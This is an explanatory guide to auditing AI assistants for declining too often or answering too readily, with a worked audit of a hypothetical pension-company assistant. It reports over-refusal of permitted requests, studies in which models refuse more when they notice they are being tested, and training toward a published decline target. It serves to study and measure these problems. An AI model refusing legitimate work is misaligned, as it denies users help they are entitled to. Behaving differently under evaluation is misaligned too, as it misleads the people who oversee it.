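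An auditor can also examine the marginal cases directly, because the forced-answer test shows how the assistant does on questions it declined. Police records have no equivalent for cars that nobody searched. The auditor ranks all the questions by a calibrated confidence score and examines those just above and just below the threshold. The assistant is overcautious if it declined questions just above the threshold and, when forced to answer them, gets them right more often than the threshold requires.

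The corresponding test for overactivity looks at the answers the assistant was least confident about. Suppose an assistant answered 700 questions and got 85% right, but got only 38 right of the 100 it was least sure about. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, those 100 answers lost 24 points. The margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, so the assistant's true accuracy on such questions is very likely below 50%, the break-even point.

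An assistant can fail the tests for both overcaution and overactivity by declining some questions it would get right and answering others it gets wrong. A stricter or looser threshold for answering would reduce one problem but worsen the other, so the assistant needs a better way to tell which questions it can answer correctly.

The auditor should base the confidence score on calibrated probabilities taken from the model's output, not on the assistant's own statement of how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence followed a model's decision to answer more closely than it followed correctness. Ranking questions by stated confidence would therefore push declined ones to the bottom even if the assistant knew the answers. Calibrated probabilities didn't reliably show this bias. If they aren't available, the auditor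 can ask each question ten times, count how often the answers agree, and calibrate the counts on questions with known answers.

### Refusals and actions need human reviewers

People have to judge from the request whether a refusal was right, because the forced-answer test can't show that. They should see refused and fulfilled requests mixed together, without the replies, so that the assistant's decisions don't influence theirs.

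Refusals are usually rare, so the auditor should review a larger share of them than of fulfilled requests, and correct for the difference when estimating totals. Suppose an assistant refuses 500 of 100,000 requests. Reviewers read all 500 refusals and 1,000 of the 99,500 fulfilled requests. They find 300 refusals of harmless requests, and 3 fulfilled requests that the assistant should have refused. Each fulfilled request in the sample represents 99.5 fulfilled requests, so the 3 represent about 300. The estimated totals for the two mistakes are about equal, although the raw counts differ a hundredfold. The second estimate is much rougher because it is based on only 3 cases, and the true total could be from about 60 to 870.

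Requests that reviewers disagree about are the closest equivalent to questions near the threshold. If the assistant refuses nearly all of them, its threshold is stricter than the typical reviewer's, and if it refuses almost none, its threshold is looser. For opinions, reviewers can label each question as settled or contested before anyone reads the replies.

To judge an action, a reviewer should see what the agent knew just before it acted, but not how things turned out. Otherwise a deletion that happened to do no harm will look like good judgement. The best reviewer is the user, who knows whether they would have approved. When the agent stopped before taking a step, the auditor can let the agent continue in a copy of the system and show the user the result. This is close to a forced answer, because it shows whether the user wanted what the agent would have done.

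### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose an assistant declines 2% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. In a month when 90% of requests are easy, it declines 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% overall. If the share of easy requests falls to 75%, the overall rate nearly doubles, to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 40% = 11.5%, even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

To compare two periods or two assistants fairly, the auditor applies the same reference mix to both:

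adjusted decline rate = sum over groups of (group's share in the reference mix × decline rate in that group)

With the first month as the reference, the adjusted rate is 5.8% in both months.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses this formula to study how often 21 open models refuse prompts about different groups of people. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more, so the raw rates exaggerate some of the differences between groups. Adjusting for this changed a group's refusal rate by up to 1.16 percentage points for one Llama model and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

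An adjusted rate can still hide a real change. If the assistant starts declining 4% of easy requests and 22% of hard ones, its adjusted rate is still 5.8% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 22%), although it now declines easy requests twice as often. The audit should also report the rate for each group. The groups must be narrow enough that requests within each one stay about equally hard over time. If the hard requests get harder, an adjustment based only on "easy" and "hard" won't account for the change.

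If an assistant keeps declining tax questions, users may stop asking them, and its overall decline rate will fall even though it would still decline those questions. Auditors can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by calculating the rate on a reference mix of questions from before users changed what they asked.

### How many requests to test

An assistant that refuses none of 3,000 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In general, zero cases in n prompts are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 / n. An assistant that receives a million harmless requests a day could therefore pass this test and still refuse 1,000 of them.

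Telling two low rates apart takes more prompts. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.05% and 0.23% | 6,800 |
| 0.05% and 0.10% | 47,000 |

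The third row uses the over-refusal rates that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Even with 6,800 prompts per model, the auditor would expect only about 3 refusals from one and 16 from the other.

These figures assume independent prompts. Sending 680 prompts ten times each gives much less information than sending 6,800 different ones, because a model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again. Translations of the same prompt have a similar problem.

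A small test set also limits what anyone can conclude about a single model. Al Hasan and Biswas put the over-refusal rate of Llama-3-8B at 4.2% (±2.5 percentage points) on XSTest and 11.1% (±0.2) on the much larger OR-Bench. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the measured rate also depends on the choice of test, which more prompts from the same test would not have revealed.

### How audits go wrong

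Testing many prompts in one conversation can cause refusals that the assistant wouldn't otherwise make. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) examined how often models fully answer a prompt that calls for a clarifying question, a refusal or a deferral. Four models each received 400 ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or nonsensical prompts under two sets of instructions, producing 3,200 replies. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a long run of refusals on the ambiguous prompts.

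Gupta then repeated the test with a separate session for each prompt and three repetitions. The run of refusals disappeared, because it had come from sending the prompts one after another in the same thread. Models still very often answered prompts they should have questioned, which was the main finding. In the original analysis, they did so at rates from 58.0% to 98.8%.

If one refusal made an assistant more likely to refuse later requests in the same conversation, that would still matter to users, who often ask several things in one chat. An auditor can test for this by sending the same harmless request in a new conversation and again after a refusal.

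Graders are another source of error because they disagree about what counts as declining. Moon found abstentions in 20% of one model's replies when a language model judged their content, but in only 1% when a rule looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. In *FalseReject* (2025), a set of harmless requests that look unsafe, Llama-3.1-405B fully complied with 56% of the requests but gave a useful and safe reply to about 75%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 44% if partial help counts as declining and about 25% if it doesn't.

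Graders that agree about over-refusal may still disagree about harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models to grade replies from the 21 models. The two graders' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. One grader found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 0.11% of toxic prompts, while the other found 1.12%. The graders disagreed mostly about replies with disclaimers or indirect help.

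In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of models that can look up documents, graders ranked the models' accuracy in almost the same order, but the average accuracy they reported differed by up to 12.1 points. This kind of grader error hardly affects a comparison between two assistants, but it could easily reverse the verdict of a forced-answer test, which compares accuracy with a fixed threshold.

People should label a sample of replies so that the auditor can measure the grader's errors and correct its count of declines. If the grader detects 90% of declines and wrongly flags 2% of answers, an observed decline rate of 6% means a true rate of about (6 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 4.5%.

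Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more and got higher safety scores. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cut such remarks out of Qwen 3 32B's reasoning and let the model continue. The model refused 54.0% of the time when it mentioned testing again and 32.9% when it didn't. A suspicious request could prompt both the remark and the refusal, so the gap doesn't prove that one causes the other. But the first paper also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it helped with harmful requests.

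Unrealistic questions can distort the measured rate of declining even if the model never mentions a test. *DeclineCraft* puts a short scenario before each question. Removing the scenarios raised the share of unanswerable questions that ten models correctly declined from 50.9% to 57.4%.

Using real requests is the best way to keep an audit from looking artificial to the assistant. If an audit has to use invented requests, the auditor can use a check from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report compares safety tests with ordinary use by how often the model mentions being tested in each. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial. The check misses models that notice a test without mentioning it.

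An audit should use the product's exact prompt, because the wording can change how often the assistant declines to answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removing the cautious language from a prompt lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

Publishing a target rate creates a different problem, because developers can train towards it without making the assistant better at choosing which questions to decline. If the target for a set of 1,000 questions were 25%, an assistant that declined 250 of them at random would meet it and still do worse than one that answered them all.

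Training can produce this kind of mismatch without any intention to cheat. Moon trained a model on two thresholds, and on new questions it answered roughly the share it had learned to answer at each. But at a threshold of 75%, which it hadn't trained on, it declined about 94% of the questions that the original model got right and that had an estimated chance of a correct answer above 75%. A heavy penalty for errors can make the problem worse. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model trained with such a penalty declined even arithmetic problems that it had always solved before.

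Medical bodies publish ranges for the rate of inconclusive results, but they also follow up patients. A regulator or buyer who wants a similar standard for assistants should publish the audit's method and the weight it gives each kind of error, but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly, so that a developer can do well on the audit only if its assistant declines the right questions.

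### Reading three measurements together

The next table compares an assistant's results with those a calibrated assistant would get on the same questions. Accuracy on declined questions comes from the forced-answer test.

| Decline rate | Selective risk | Accuracy on declined questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Higher | Overcautious |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | Overactive |
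| As predicted | Higher | Higher | Declines the wrong questions |
| Higher | As predicted | Higher | Overcautious, but also answers some questions it should decline |
| Higher | Higher | As predicted or lower | Knows less than the prediction assumed |
| Lower | Lower | As predicted or higher | Knows more than the prediction assumed |
| As predicted | As predicted | As predicted | No sign of a problem overall, so check each subject |

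Any two of the three columns leave important possibilities open. Davidov and colleagues' model reached 91% accuracy in mathematics by declining 90% of the problems. Whether that was too many depends on the penalty and on how many of the declined problems the model could have solved.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a similar puzzle in a leading model, ChatGPT Astra. The test uses multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, half of which have no correct option. Astra was right on 54% of the questions it answered, compared with 26% to 38% for the other seven models, but it also declined to answer 63% of the questions that had a correct option.

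The published figures imply that Astra declined about 74% of the questions with no correct option, so removing the right answer only modestly changed how often it declined. They also imply that when there was a correct option and Astra chose to answer, it was right about nine times in ten. This suggests a very strict threshold for answering, but it doesn't prove that Astra was overcautious, because the questions it declined may have been much harder. Forcing Astra to answer those questions would settle whether it was overcautious.

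### A worked audit

A hypothetical pension company has an assistant that answers customers' questions, drafts letters and changes payment details. The assistant declined 18% of requests in June, up from about 11% in May, and managers want to know whether it has become too cautious.

The auditor counts a reply as a decline if the customer gets nothing they can use, and counts a clarifying question only if the conversation ends without an answer. A random sample of 2,000 June requests contains 360 declines:

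| Type of request | Sample | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 1,600 | 320 (20%) |
| Letter or form | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Change to an account | 100 | 10 (10%) |

Pension specialists, who didn't see the replies, sorted the factual questions into 1,000 simple ones, which depended on a single rule, and 600 complex ones. The assistant declined 5% of the simple questions and 45% of the complex ones, or 20% overall. In a sample from May, it declined simple and complex questions at the same rates, but only 15% of the factual questions were complex, so it declined 11% overall. The overall rate rose because customers asked harder questions after new pension rules came into force in June, not because the assistant had become more cautious.

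The assistant could still have been too cautious in both months. The company considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good, so the assistant should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. To estimate that likelihood, the auditor calibrates a confidence score on a separate set of 500 questions with known answers, then applies it to the sample. The score is below 75% for 60 simple questions and 180 complex ones, so a calibrated assistant would decline 240 of the 1,600 questions, or 15%. Based on the scores, about 5% of its answers would be wrong, and it would get about 40% of the declined questions right if it had to answer them.

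The assistant declined 320 questions. It got 71 of its 1,280 answers wrong, a selective risk of 5.5%, which is close to the prediction. When the auditor made it answer the 320 declined questions, each in a new conversation with the same documents, it got 187 right, or 58%. That is well below the threshold, so the average does not prove overcaution, but it is well above the predicted 40%. In the table of explanations, this pattern corresponds to an assistant that is overcautious but also answers some questions it should decline.

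Splitting the questions by confidence score confirms it.

| Confidence score | Assistant's decision | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or higher | Answered | 1,240 | 1,190 | 96% |
| 75% or higher | Declined | 120 | 106 | 88% |
| Below 75% | Answered | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| Below 75% | Declined | 200 | 81 | 41% |

Answering the 120 questions in the second row would have earned 106 − 3 × 14 = 64 points. Declining the 40 in the third row would have saved 3 × 21 − 19 = 44 points. Together, these changes would have raised the score from 996 to 1,104 and lowered the decline rate to the predicted 15%.

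The evidence is weaker close to the threshold. Of the 120 declined questions, 40 had scores between 75% and 85%, and the assistant got 32 of those right. With so few questions, the true accuracy could be below 75%. The evidence of overcaution comes mainly from the other 80 questions, of which the assistant got 74 right.

Another grader reads 200 of the replies and disagrees with the first grader on 6, all long answers that recommend speaking to an adviser. Reclassifying those 6 changes the decline rate slightly but does not change the pattern.

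Two advisers then review the 300 requests for letters and forms without seeing what the assistant did. They would have refused 12, and the assistant refused 10 of those. It also refused 20 of the other 288, an over-refusal rate of 7%. Most of the 20 came from people dealing with a dead relative's pension, which the assistant's instructions list as a possible sign of fraud. The company can rewrite that instruction straight away. It can't conclude much from the 2 requests the assistant wrongly accepted, so the auditor orders a separate test with several hundred attempts at fraud.

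The sample of account changes is too small to judge the assistant by. Customers approved 9 of the 10 changes the assistant asked about, and complained about 1 of the 90 it made without asking. The auditor therefore stages 200 cases in a copy of the system. Half of them include a detail that should make the assistant stop, such as a new bank account in someone else's name.

For the factual questions, the auditor advises against simply telling the assistant to be less cautious. That might release the 120 good answers, but it would probably also release some of the 200 bad ones, and it would do nothing about the 40 questions the assistant answered but should have declined. The company decides to have the assistant draft an answer to every question and to release only drafts with a confidence score of at least 75%. Before making this change for customers, the company repeats the audit on 1,600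 new questions from July, because the June questions helped it choose the change and would probably make the result look better than it is.
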